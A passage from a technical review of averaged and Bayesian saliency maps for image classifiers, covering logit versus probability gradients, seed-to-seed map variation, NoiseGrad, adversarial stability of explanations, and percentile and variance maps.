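The theorem doesn't cover most of Bykov and colleagues' experiments, which use other variants, LRP-ε and LRP-CMP. In these variants, the rules for dividing the output depend on the weights of the particular network. Their maps can still be averaged, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the average is the explanation of the mean predictor.

### Absolute values break the equality

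The map of Simonyan and colleagues takes the absolute value of each derivative, which is not a linear operation. If one network has a gradient of $+1$ at a pixel and another has $-1$, the mean gradient is 0, and so is its absolute value, but the mean of the absolute values is 1. The pixel is therefore black if we average before taking the absolute value and bright if we average afterwards.

Both results are correct. The mean predictor doesn't respond to a small change in this pixel because the two networks' responses cancel, but each network does respond, and a user who cares about typical sensitivity would want to see that. The mean of the absolute values is always at least as large as the absolute value of the mean, and the two are equal only where all the gradients share a sign. If a paper reports an average saliency map without specifying whether absolute values were taken before or after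 averaging, readers can't tell what its dark pixels mean.

Taking the largest of the three colour channels causes a similar discrepancy even when no derivative is negative. If one network has a derivative of 1 for red and 0 for the other colours at a pixel, and a second network has 1 for green and 0 for the others, both maps have the value 1 there, and so does their average. Averaging the gradients first gives 0.5 for red and 0.5 for green, so the maximum is only 0.5.

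Grad-CAM falls outside the theorem because it ends with a ReLU, which is not linear, and because it depends on feature maps inside the network. The seventh feature map of one independently trained network need not detect the same pattern as the seventh of another. One can still average finished Grad-CAM maps, but some authors average earlier in the calculation. Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, scale each sample's Grad-CAM weights by that sample's confidence, average the weights, then combine the feature maps and apply the ReLU. They call the result a Bayesian saliency map, but it is not a mean of maps. At a cell where one sample's weighted sum is $+1$ and another's is $-1$, averaging the finished maps gives 0.5, while applying the ReLU to the average gives 0.

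### Averaging logits or probabilities

The theorem does not specify which output to average. A Bayesian classifier averages probabilities, and *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) calls the resulting list of probabilities by its usual name, the Bayesian model average. Bykov and colleagues define the prediction in the same way, but their theorem concerns the average of the network output before it becomes a probability. When the theorem is applied to logits, the mean map explains the mean logit, which the classifier never uses to make its prediction.

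The difference can be large. In the following example, two networks distinguish cats from dogs, and "lead" means the cat logit minus the dog logit. The first network depends only on $x_1$ and the second only on $x_2$.

| | Lead | Probability of cat | Gradient of lead at $x_1$, $x_2$ | Gradient of probability at $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 4.6 | 0.99 | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0 |
| Second network | 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.25 |
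| Average | 2.3 | 0.745 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.005, 0.125 |

The averaged logit gradients make the two pixels equally bright. But the classifier's prediction, 0.745, is 25 times as sensitive to $x_2$ as to $x_1$, because the first network is so confident that a small change in $x_1$ hardly alters its probability. The average lead of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of 0.91, whereas the classifier outputs 0.745.

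The two averages can favour different classes. If three networks have leads of 6, −2 and −2, the average lead is positive and favours "cat". Their probabilities of "cat" are about 0.998, 0.119 and 0.119, and the average of 0.41 favours "dog". A map of the mean logits would then explain a decision that the classifier didn't make.

For the prediction actually made, one should therefore average the gradients of the probabilities. The theorem applies to them as well, since the gradient is linear whatever the output:

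$$\nabla\bar p(c)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p_s(c)\Big(\nabla z_{s,c}-\sum_k p_s(k)\,\nabla z_{s,k}\Big)$$

Here $z_{s,c}$ is the logit of class $c$ in sample $s$. The shift argument of Srinivas and Fleuret also does not apply to this average, because the subtraction removes any function $g_s$ common to all the logits of network $s$. In a mean of logit gradients, the average of the $\nabla g_s$ remains. This average would shrink if the functions $g_s$ differed at random between networks, but networks with the same architecture and training data may well have part of $g_s$ in common.

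Probability gradients can also mislead a reader who wants to know which pixels produced the prediction. In the table, the first network supplies two thirds of the averaged probability but almost none of the map. The map correctly shows what would change the prediction. Integrated Gradients of the probability is better for finding the pixels that produced it, because it also counts the changes in probability along the path from the baseline, before the first network became confident.

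### Several strategies behind one map

If half of the plausible networks recognise a cat by its ears alone and the other half by its whiskers alone, the mean map shows ears and whiskers at half strength. The map would look the same if every network used both features equally, so a reader can't tell the two cases apart.

The mean also hides uncommon strategies. If one network in twenty depends heavily on a watermark and the others ignore it, the watermark appears in the mean map at a twentieth of its strength in that network. Bykov and colleagues judged 5 per cent of the maximum to be about the limit of what a viewer can see, so this watermark would be barely visible. Other summaries recover some of this information. Bykov and colleagues also compute percentiles at each pixel, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (2024) adds the standard deviation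 and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). But all of these are computed one pixel at a time, so they can show that the networks disagree about the ears and about the whiskers, but not that the networks using one ignore the other.

To find such patterns, Bykov and colleagues sort whole maps into groups. Their example uses a small convolutional network trained with dropout and a picture of trousers from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. They draw many maps for this one picture, bring them to a common scale and shrink them by averaging neighbouring pixels. Then they link each map to the maps most similar to it. If the maps fell into completely separate groups, a matrix computed from these links would have one eigenvalue of zero for each group. In real data the groups are connected, so they estimate the number of groups by counting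 the eigenvalues close to zero before the first large jump. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a group.

The procedure returned seven groups of maps for the trousers, with visibly different averages. Bykov and colleagues interpret each group as a decision-making pattern and suggest measuring the pattern's strength by the group's share of the maps. In 2021, they wrote that the method uncovers several distinct prediction strategies within a Bayesian network, and they identified these with the modes (separate peaks) of the posterior. In the 2025 journal version, they no longer assume that the groups correspond to separate peaks, and they describe the clustering as exploratory.

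The later reading is better. All the samples came from one trained network with different units switched off. This kind of dropout switches off whole feature maps, and a small network has few of them, so some of the seven groups may only reflect which important feature maps were missing. Different strategies also don't require separate peaks. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* cites work that found broad valleys of weight settings where training error is very low but networks make meaningfully different predictions on new pictures. A more convincing test would be to cover the pixels that one group depends on and check that its outputs change more than those of the other groups. The trousers example shows that one picture can have visibly different explanations under one approximate posterior, but the number seven has no wider significance.

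How well the average map represents each group depends on how much the groups' maps overlap. In an idealised case, $m$ strategies are equally common and their maps have the same overall strength but no overlap. The cosine similarity between the mean map and each strategy's map, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, is then $1/\sqrt m$. For seven strategies that is 0.38, so the mean would not closely resemble any of them. The trousers maps probably overlap more than this, since the 2021 caption describes them as absolute gradients, which have no negative values to cancel.

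If a hospital uses the averaged prediction of twenty networks, the mean of their probability gradients is an exact map of how that prediction responds to the pixels, even if it describes each individual network poorly. If the hospital trains twenty networks but uses only one, that network's own map is the relevant one, though the mean map can still show which features remain important across networks. Averaging also suppresses artefacts of the random starting weights, according to *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023).

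An alternative to averaging maps is to look for a single map that scores well on average across many networks. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) trains a separate program to produce maps and scores each map against classifiers sampled during training, on the theory that ordinary training approximately samples from the posterior. Half of the time it uses the latest classifier, and otherwise it picks an earlier one at random. A penalty stops the program from marking the whole picture. In the cat example, such a program would be rewarded for marking both ears and whiskers fully, because a map without the whiskers would score badly with half of the networks. The resulting map helps find everything that might matter, but it isn't the gradient of any prediction.

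### Other maps called Bayesian

Two other kinds of map carry a Bayesian label although they keep the network's weights fixed.

Variational saliency maps treat the map $m$ as unknown, with a prior over maps, which might favour smooth ones, and a likelihood that measures how well a map accounts for the classifier's outputs on perturbed images. Bayes' rule combines these into a posterior over maps, which variational inference approximates. The spread of this posterior measures uncertainty about which map best explains a given classifier. More training data would narrow the posterior over weights and so reduce the differences between the maps of networks sampled from it, but the posterior over maps for a fixed classifier could stay as wide as before. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) describes a related method in which the classifier contains a hidden variable for the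 location of the cue that identifies the object. Training estimates this variable together with the weights. The uncertainty is again about a location in the image rather than the choice of network.

Bayesian Teaching takes its name from a model of the person who receives the explanation. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, choose explanations by how likely they are to lead a simulated learner to the classifier's decision. For heat maps, the explanation is a mask that shows some pixels and hides others. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) gives the calculation, in which a fixed, already trained ResNet-50 network takes the part of the learner. It draws 1,000 smooth random masks $m_i$ from a prior, applies each to the picture, and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability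 $Q$ that the network then gives to class $c$:

$$E[M\mid x,c]\approx\frac{\sum_i m_i\,Q(c\mid x,m_i)}{\sum_i Q(c\mid x,m_i)}$$

If there were only two masks, and the classifier gave "cat" a probability of 0.9 with the left half of the picture visible and 0.1 with the right half visible, the map would be 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right. A pixel is bright if the class tends to get a high probability when that pixel is visible. Like the Bayesian saliency map, this map is a posterior mean, but it averages over masks. Yang and colleagues note that the calculation is mathematically equivalent to RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanations), an existing method that hides random parts of the picture, so the same heat map can appear in the literature with or without the word "Bayesian".

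## Whether averaged maps are more reliable than single maps

People who recommend averaging saliency maps usually say it makes the maps more reliable, which can mean at least three things. An averaged map might depend less on the random start of training, so that a second team with the same data would get nearly the same map. It might be harder to change with small or hostile edits to the picture. Or it might be more faithful to the model. The evidence is good for the first claim, disputed for the second and thin for the third.

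### The random start of training

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured the effect of the random start of training. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The copies differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training pictures. Their accuracies ranged from 87.4 to 89.1 per cent, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer any one of them.

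For each picture they computed the mean map $\mu$ of the 30 networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel, and compared the overall size of the two:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 1, the pattern that the networks have in common is as strong as the typical deviation of a single network's map from it. These are the average ratios on Imagenette for several methods:

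| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

SHAP estimates each pixel's average contribution over many combinations of visible and hidden pixels. For the gradient of ResNet18, the noise is about 70 per cent larger than the signal. SmoothGrad makes maps look cleaner, but here it didn't make the networks agree more. Only for Grad-CAM is the signal larger than the noise, perhaps partly because its coarse grid hides fine differences. Woerl and colleagues also show hand-picked examples, including a golf ball, in which the bright areas for two networks hardly overlap.

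The two sources of randomness are the networks' initial weights and the order of the training pictures. In further networks that shared the same initial weights and differed only in the order of the pictures, the gradient's ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so the initial weights account for only part of the noise. A slower, more conventional training procedure gave a similar ratio of 0.79. In small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, extra layers and ReLUs increased the noise, and wider layers reduced it.

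Averaging the maps of $n$ independently trained networks divides the noise by $\sqrt n$. Three networks bring the gradient's ratio from 0.59 to about 1, but a ratio of 3 requires about 26. Thirty networks multiply any ratio by about 5.5, and fifty multiply it by about 7. The paper's claim that this brings every method well above 1 is slightly too optimistic. Thirty maps with nothing in common would still have a measured ratio of about $1/\sqrt{30}\approx 0.18$, because their average would not be exactly zero. SHAP's measured ratio is only 0.25 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. After correction for this effect, an average of 30 such maps has a ratio just under 1.

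Woerl and colleagues used Imagenette instead of the full ImageNet because training so many networks takes a lot of compute. They kept the architecture and training settings fixed, so their average still depends on those choices. They did not test vision transformers.

Equally accurate classifiers can have very different gradients. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove this for a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a function $h(x)$. They take any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function $g(x)$ and add a constant to it in each region where the classifier gives one answer, so that the result has the same sign as $h$ there. The new classifier gives every input the same label as the old one, but its gradient equals that of $g$ everywhere except in a thin strip along the boundaries between regions.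 Unlike the shift argument of Srinivas and Fleuret, this construction preserves only the labels, not the probabilities.

The differences are large in practice too. On German Credit, a set of loan records, Black and colleagues found that networks of similar accuracy agreed on average on fewer than two of the five most important features. Across seven datasets, averaging over an ensemble roughly doubled agreement on their main measures. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) also reports more similar explanations after ensembling, on five financial datasets. This effect is expected, since an average of independent runs nearly always varies less than the runs themselves, so the more useful finding is how much single maps vary.

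A researcher who wants a statistic over many pictures may not need to train many networks. *CASE* (2025) trained DenseNet-201, a 201-layer network, five times with different seeds and measured how distinct the maps for different classes were. The distribution of the results hardly changed between seeds. Deviations in individual maps can cancel out in a statistic over many pictures.

### Adding noise to the weights

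NoiseGrad is a much cheaper method that starts from a single trained network. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, multiply every weight $\hat w_j$ by a random factor close to 1, compute the map of the altered network, and average the maps over several repetitions:

$$w_j=\hat w_j\,\eta_j,\qquad \eta_j\sim\mathcal N(1,\sigma^2)$$

Ten repetitions were enough in their experiments. They recommend increasing $\sigma$ until the network has lost about 5 per cent of its advantage over guessing. A ten-class network with 90 per cent accuracy has an advantage of 80 points, so one would add noise until its accuracy fell to 86 per cent. They interpret the noisy networks as samples from a "tempered" posterior, one deliberately widened to include somewhat worse networks. The idea is that some of these networks will have a decision boundary close to the picture, where the gradient is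 most informative.

The test of the method used 256 pictures of handwritten digits placed on random photographs. The photographs contained no information about the digits, so a good map should highlight the digit.

| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change under small edits (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 |
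| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 |
| Both together | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 |

NoiseGrad made the map more than three times as stable under small edits. The map's faithfulness score, which measures how well its values predict the effect of removing pixels, rose by only 0.02, while the scores of individual pictures had a spread of about 0.15. The paper correctly describes a significant improvement in quality across several criteria, but the gain was much larger in stability than in faithfulness.

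NoiseGrad averages maps from networks sampled close to one trained network, so the result can still depend on the random start of that network's training. If a second team trained a network from another random start and it used different features, the two teams' averaged maps could disagree.

### Hostile changes to the picture

Unlike the edits in the NoiseGrad test, adversarial attacks are small changes to a picture designed to mislead the classifier. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps. An attack can change the saliency map a great deal even if the predicted class stays the same.

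In *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti tested whether averaging makes maps more reliable. They computed LRP maps for MNIST handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the Bayesian networks, they took up to 100 posterior samples, some by variational inference and some by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC simulates a particle moving through the space of weights. Its samples approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough, but it is too slow for large networks.

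They measured stability by the overlap between the strongest pixels before and after the attack. If $\mathrm{Top}_k(R)$ is the set of the $k$ per cent of pixels with the largest absolute values in map $R$, and $\tilde x$ is the attacked picture, the score is

$$\frac{|\mathrm{Top}_k(R(x))\cap \mathrm{Top}_k(R(\tilde x))|}{|\mathrm{Top}_k(R(x))|}$$

In one example, an FGSM attack on a digit did not change the predicted class of either network. With $k=30$, the single network's map scored 0.46 and the Bayesian map 0.68, while two random selections of 30 per cent of the pixels would average 0.30. In tests on 500 pictures from each dataset, Bayesian maps were more stable than the maps of single networks, including networks trained on attacked pictures. They also did better against attacks designed to change the explanation without changing the prediction. The improvement was modest on CIFAR-10,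 the most complex dataset.

The paper's text describes averaging the maps, but its formula averages the scores of the individual networks, so it isn't entirely clear which was computed for the Bayesian networks. If the attack changes each map in a different place, the averaged map could be stable even though every individual map has a low score.

Carbone and colleagues explain the result geometrically. Realistic pictures fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and training determines the network's output on that surface but not off it. The part of the gradient along the surface describes how the output changes between realistic pictures. The part perpendicular to the surface is almost arbitrary, and attacks exploit this part.

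Suppose a corner pixel $x_2$ is black ($x_2=0$) in every training picture, and the classifier computes $f=x_1+ax_2$. The data don't constrain $a$, so positive and negative values are equally plausible. Each network has the gradient $(1,a)$, and an attacker can exploit a large $a$ by lightening the corner slightly. The average gradient is $(1,0)$, only the part the data determined. The theorem generalises this. Every network that fits the data has a counterpart with the same outputs on the surface and the opposite perpendicular gradient, so the perpendicular gradients cancel in the average.

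The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, infinite data, complete convergence of training and a prior that does not favour either member of such a pair. It also applies to the exact average, whereas an average over 100 samples is typically still off by 0.5 if $a$ has a standard deviation of 5. The theorem describes the gradient at pictures on the surface, but an attacked picture usually lies off it. The argument therefore gives a good reason to expect the mean map to omit arbitrary directions, but it doesn't directly show that the map stays the same under attack.

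The experiments have a more serious problem. The group's earlier work claimed that Bayesian networks keep their classifications under attack, but *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) reports several errors in the code for that work. The attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks. It should have used the gradient of the loss for the averaged prediction, which gives a stronger attack. Very large logits caused numerical overflow, so the gradient was zero for many pictures. The code also applied softmax twice. The next table shows the accuracy on MNIST under 40 steps of PGD.

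| Source of posterior samples | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Feng and colleagues did not repeat the study of explanations, and they accept the theory for the infinite limit. However, *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* gives the same averaged-gradient formula for its attacks on Bayesian networks and cites the earlier robustness results as its motivation. If gradients vanished in this study too, FGSM would have left some pictures unchanged, and any map would get a perfect score on them. Vanishing gradients could also explain why map stability and prediction stability were strongly correlated in the Bayesian networks, since a weak attack leaves both the map and the prediction intact. Carbone and colleagues instead interpret the correlation as a sign that successful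 attacks on Bayesian networks follow genuine directions of change in the data.

The attacks on the map itself are better evidence because they don't depend on the classification loss, but they ran for only ten steps. Until someone repeats the experiments with corrected attacks, the claim that Bayesian maps resist hostile edits remains unproven. Later work on classification no longer assumes that Bayesian networks are robust. For example, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) uses an ordinary variational network as its undefended baseline and adds explicit defences.

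### Stability and faithfulness

A program that always draws a bright disc in the centre, regardless of the picture or the network, has a perfect overlap score under every attack and an infinite signal-to-noise ratio. Because its map explains nothing, neither measure can establish that a map is faithful.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between networks. Suppose we want to know a value $t$ at some pixel, and the map of network $s$ gives $t+b+e_s$. The error $b$ comes from the saliency method and is the same for all networks, while the errors $e_s$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $v$. The expected squared error of an average over $S$ networks is

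$$b^2+\frac{v}{S}$$

With $b=0.3$ and $v=0.25$, this is 0.34 for one network and 0.10 for 25, and it cannot fall below 0.09. A unit that is saturated in every network causes such a shared error, because the pixel that feeds it is black on every gradient map and therefore on their average.

High stability can even be a bad sign. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, a method that rewrites a network as the difference of two convex functions. With random weights in the last three layers of a VGG16 network, SplitLRP ranked the pixels almost exactly as before (rank correlation of about 1.00), although structural similarity fell to around 0.5. These layers turn the features into class scores. A map that ranks pixels the same way without their trained weights can hardly explain why the network chose one class over another, and averaging such maps over many networks would not help.

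Similar maps also don't imply similar computations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared the paths by which trained and partly randomised networks pass evidence back to the pixels. For individual pictures, the change in these paths was almost unrelated to the change in the map (rank correlations of at most 0.19). Because the comparison involved randomised networks, it doesn't show how often two well-trained networks reach the same map by different computations.

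Networks can also agree on a wrong cue. Suppose every malignant mole in a training set was photographed next to a ruler. Most networks trained on these pictures will probably use the ruler, and the averaged map will show it more clearly than a single map would. This map is faithful because the networks do use the ruler, but their agreement doesn't show that the ruler is medically relevant. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that its region-level measures of shortcut use were stable across training seeds, even though individual maps can vary. Retraining with a new seed is therefore a poor way to detect a shortcut in the training data.

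Whether an averaged map is more faithful also depends on which model it is supposed to explain. It can be exact for an averaged classifier, but it leaves out what is specific to a single network. The pattern common to the networks accounts for a share of $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$ of the squared strength of a typical single map. In the figures of Woerl and colleagues, ResNet18 gradient maps have a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0.59, so the common share is about 26 per cent and nearly three quarters is specific to the individual network. For Grad-CAM at the last layer, the common share is about 85 per cent.

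Woerl and colleagues call the part of a map that is specific to one classifier noise because they want to learn about the data, for example which features of a tissue sample predict the course of a disease. A hospital that wants to know why its own classifier made a mistake needs that part. The hospital could switch to the averaged classifier, so that the averaged map describes the model in use. But this requires more computation for every prediction, and Bayesian versions of a classifier can be less accurate, as was the case for some deepfake detectors.

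### Which networks the average includes

An average over posterior samples also depends on how the samples were obtained. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) confirms that common variational methods stay close to one solution, and *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) treats an ensemble as a few single points. According to *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), dropout samples are unlikely to converge to the true posterior and can form separate peaks that the true posterior doesn't have. Two Bayesian saliency maps of the same picture can therefore differ because one team used dropout and the other an ensemble.

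Even samples from around a single solution can give different explanations. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, studied networks that recognise voltage disturbances in a power grid. They drew posterior samples from a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the weights of one trained network. Three samples correctly identified a signal as a sag (a brief drop in voltage) combined with flicker, but their maps differed in whether they attributed the answer to the sag, the flicker or both.

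Chen and colleagues knew the position of each disturbance, so they could check the maps against it. They summarised the samples by percentiles. A low percentile has a large value only where nearly all the samples mark the signal. Low percentiles located distinctive disturbances, such as sags and oscillatory transients (short bursts of high-frequency voltage), significantly more sharply. For other disturbances, the results depended on the type. This is evidence for looking at what the samples have in common, but not for averaging them, because a low percentile is not an average. The result also may not hold for gradient maps of pictures, because the signals were one-dimensional and the maps came from covering parts of them.

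## Maps of disagreement between explanations

A low percentile is one of several ways to summarise how saliency maps differ between plausible networks. The most direct is the explanation-variance map, which gives the variance of the saliency values at each pixel:

$$V_i(x)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(R_{w_s,i}(x)-\bar R_i(x)\big)^2$$

Here $R_{w_s,i}(x)$ is the value that posterior sample $s$ gives to pixel $i$, and $\bar R_i(x)$ is the value of the Bayesian saliency map at that pixel. Most authors display the standard deviation rather than the variance because it has the same units as the saliency values.

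The two three-pixel networks have the maps 3, 2, 1 and 2, 3, 1, so the standard deviations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A pixel is bright in the variance map if another plausible network would probably give it a different importance. If we draw two networks at random from the posterior, the average squared difference between their values at pixel $i$ is $2V_i$, so a standard deviation of 0.5 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.7. A dark pixel may be important in every network or unimportant in every network, and only the mean map can tell these cases apart.

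### Disagreement about the map and doubt about the prediction

Gurram, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Explanations*, were among the first to bring uncertainty about the weights into saliency maps. They argued that a human analyst needs to know how confident the model is in its prediction, and proposed measuring this confidence with "uncertainty induced saliency maps" obtained by Bayesian learning. They also investigated whether uncertainty in the scores and in the maps helps to detect out-of-distribution pictures, which are unlike the training data.

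However, variation between maps differs from uncertainty about the prediction. Suppose two networks compute the "cat" score minus the "dog" score as $2x+3$ and $2x-3$. At $x=0$ they give "cat" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, but both gradients are 2, so the explanation variance is zero. Conversely, the two three-pixel networks give identical probabilities when $x_1=x_2$, but their maps differ. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) therefore distinguishes uncertainty in an explanation from an explanation of uncertainty. The two are directly related only in special cases, such as when the explanation variance equals a share of the predictive variance.

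Chen and colleagues tested whether the maps vary more on unfamiliar inputs, where the training data constrain the networks less, by adding noise to their voltage signals that was absent from the training data. At the mildest noise level, accuracy fell from 98 to 50 per cent, but the average standard deviation of the maps rose only from 0.046 to 0.048. When they also added background harmonics (distortions at multiples of the mains frequency), accuracy fell to 46 per cent and the standard deviation was 0.043, lower than for clean signals. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles did widen in every condition, from 0.117 to between 0.125 and 0.158. On this evidence, explanation variance would be a weak indicator that a classifier is failing.

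The variance can also be large when the networks agree about which pixels matter. If one network's map is 4, 2, 0 and another's is 2, 1, 0, both divide the importance in the same proportions. But the standard deviations are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the variance map repeats the mean map's pattern. Dividing each map by its total before computing the variance removes this effect. If each network explains its own top class, the variance includes disagreement about the class as well as about the evidence for it. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, therefore fix one class for all the networks.

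Some saliency methods are random themselves. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes randomly altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for them, so two runs on the same network can differ. The total variance then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_i)=\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[R_i\mid w]\big)+\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(R_i\mid w)\big]$$

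The first term of the sum comes from differences between networks, and the second from LIME's randomness. If the standard deviation is 0.3 between networks and 0.4 between runs on the same network, the observed standard deviation is 0.5, and most of the variance comes from LIME's randomness. Running LIME once per network gives only the total, so separating the two terms requires several runs on each network.

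### Percentile, union and intersection maps

*How Much Can I Trust You?* introduced B-LRP (Bayesian LRP), which computes an LRP map for every posterior sample and then takes a chosen percentile at each pixel. If a pixel has positive relevance at the 5th percentile, about 95 per cent of the samples give it positive relevance.

The paper's main example is a photograph that a VGG16 network classified as a castle. Standard LRP gave positive relevance to the castle but also to a gas lamppost. In the 5th-percentile map, computed from 100 dropout passes, the castle's relevance stayed positive and the lamppost's became negative. In the 95th-percentile map the lamppost's relevance was positive, so its sign varied across the passes.

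With made-up values for 20 samples, the 5th percentile is simply the lowest value:

| Pixel | Values in the 20 samples | Mean | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 10 at 0.4, 10 at 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Lamppost | 17 at 0.5, 3 at −0.1 | 0.41 | −0.1 |

In this example, 17 of the 20 networks use the lamppost as evidence for "castle", yet it disappears from the 5th-percentile map. A low-percentile map includes a pixel only if it is evidence for the class in nearly all the networks, so a missing pixel may still be relevant. The example also doesn't show that the standard map was wrong, because that map explains the network with dropout switched off, which may well use the lamppost.

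Pixel-removal tests give some support to the low percentiles. On 1,000 handwritten digits, replacing the top-ranked pixels with random values lowered the class score faster with the 5th-percentile ranking than with the standard LRP ranking. The advantage lasted for roughly the first 12 per cent of pixels, after which the low percentiles were worse at finding moderately relevant ones. The 5th percentile also did better on 300 ImageNet pictures. In another experiment, a classifier had learned to recognise horses partly by a watermark in the corner of the photographs. The watermark's relevance was still positive at the 5th percentile, which is evidence that the classifier uses this shortcut systematically.

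Bykov and colleagues call the 5th-percentile map the intersection and the 95th-percentile map the union. For a picture of a cat, the intersection contained only the eyes and nose. The ordinary map covered almost the whole cat except the whiskers, which the union added. They also propose a UAI⁺ map (from "union and intersection"), which colours each pixel by the share of samples that give it clearly positive relevance.

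Percentile maps describe each pixel separately, so they need not resemble the map of any network. If half the networks give the ears a relevance of 1 and the whiskers 0, and the other half do the reverse, the intersection is 0 everywhere and the union is 1 at both the ears and the whiskers. Each network's relevance adds up to 1, but the intersection adds up to 0 and the union to 2. They therefore lose completeness, even when every individual map has it.

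To compare the maps, Bykov and colleagues used 10,000 pictures of digits on random photographic backgrounds, with 100 LRP maps for each. One score is the share of positive relevance that falls on the digit. The other, the ranking score, is the probability that a randomly chosen digit pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen background pixel, so 0.5 is chance. These are the results for an ensemble of 100 networks:

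| Map | Ranking score | Share of positive relevance on the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Intersection | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Union | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| UAI⁺ | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union shows more of what the networks have learned about the digit, while the intersection omits much of the digit but is reliable where it is positive. But incomplete coverage can't explain a ranking score as low as 0.16, because a map that marked a few digit pixels and was zero everywhere else would score slightly above 0.5.

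The signs of the LRP values offer a better explanation. Suppose relevance varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 for a digit pixel and 0.1 for a background pixel. The 5th percentiles are then about −1.64 and −0.16, and the 95th percentiles are about 1.64 and 0.16. The intersection therefore ranks the digit below the background, the union ranks it above, and the average shows no difference, as in the table. If this is what happened, the union scored well mainly because relevance varied more on the digit, so it acted largely as an explanation-variance map.

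The intersection's advantage in the share of positive relevance on the digit also depends on the source of the samples. With a Laplace approximation, its share was 0.78, below the average map's 0.85, and varied widely between pictures (a standard deviation of 0.41), perhaps because no pixel stayed positive in some of them.

On tissue images in which pathologists had marked the cancer cells, the ranking score rose steadily from 0.60 at the 1st percentile to 0.72 at the 99th, while the average map scored 0.66. Bykov and colleagues suggest low percentiles for finding the regions most likely to be cancerous and high percentiles for screening, where overlooking a small tumour is the worst error. High percentiles scored better at covering the marked cells, but the gain is small compared with the variation between images (a standard deviation of about 0.17).

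Percentiles also need many samples. With only five networks, the 5th percentile is just the lowest of five values. If the samples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, a new sample's value falls between the $k$-th and $\ell$-th smallest of $S$ earlier values with probability

$$\frac{\ell-k}{S+1}$$

if ties have no effect. For the lowest and highest of five networks this is 0.67, and for the 5th and 95th of 100 samples it is 0.89. Chen and colleagues point out that this guarantee concerns new samples from the same method, not the ideal posterior. A range computed from dropout passes can contain the right share of further dropout passes and still miss the map of a separately trained network.

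### The coefficient of variation

Showing a mean map and a standard-deviation map side by side leaves the viewer to combine them. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro propose a single map, the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$\mathrm{CV}_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\bar R_i}$$

(Their printed formula for $\sigma_i$ omits the square root and so gives the variance. With the variance, the ratio would change whenever someone rescaled all the maps.)

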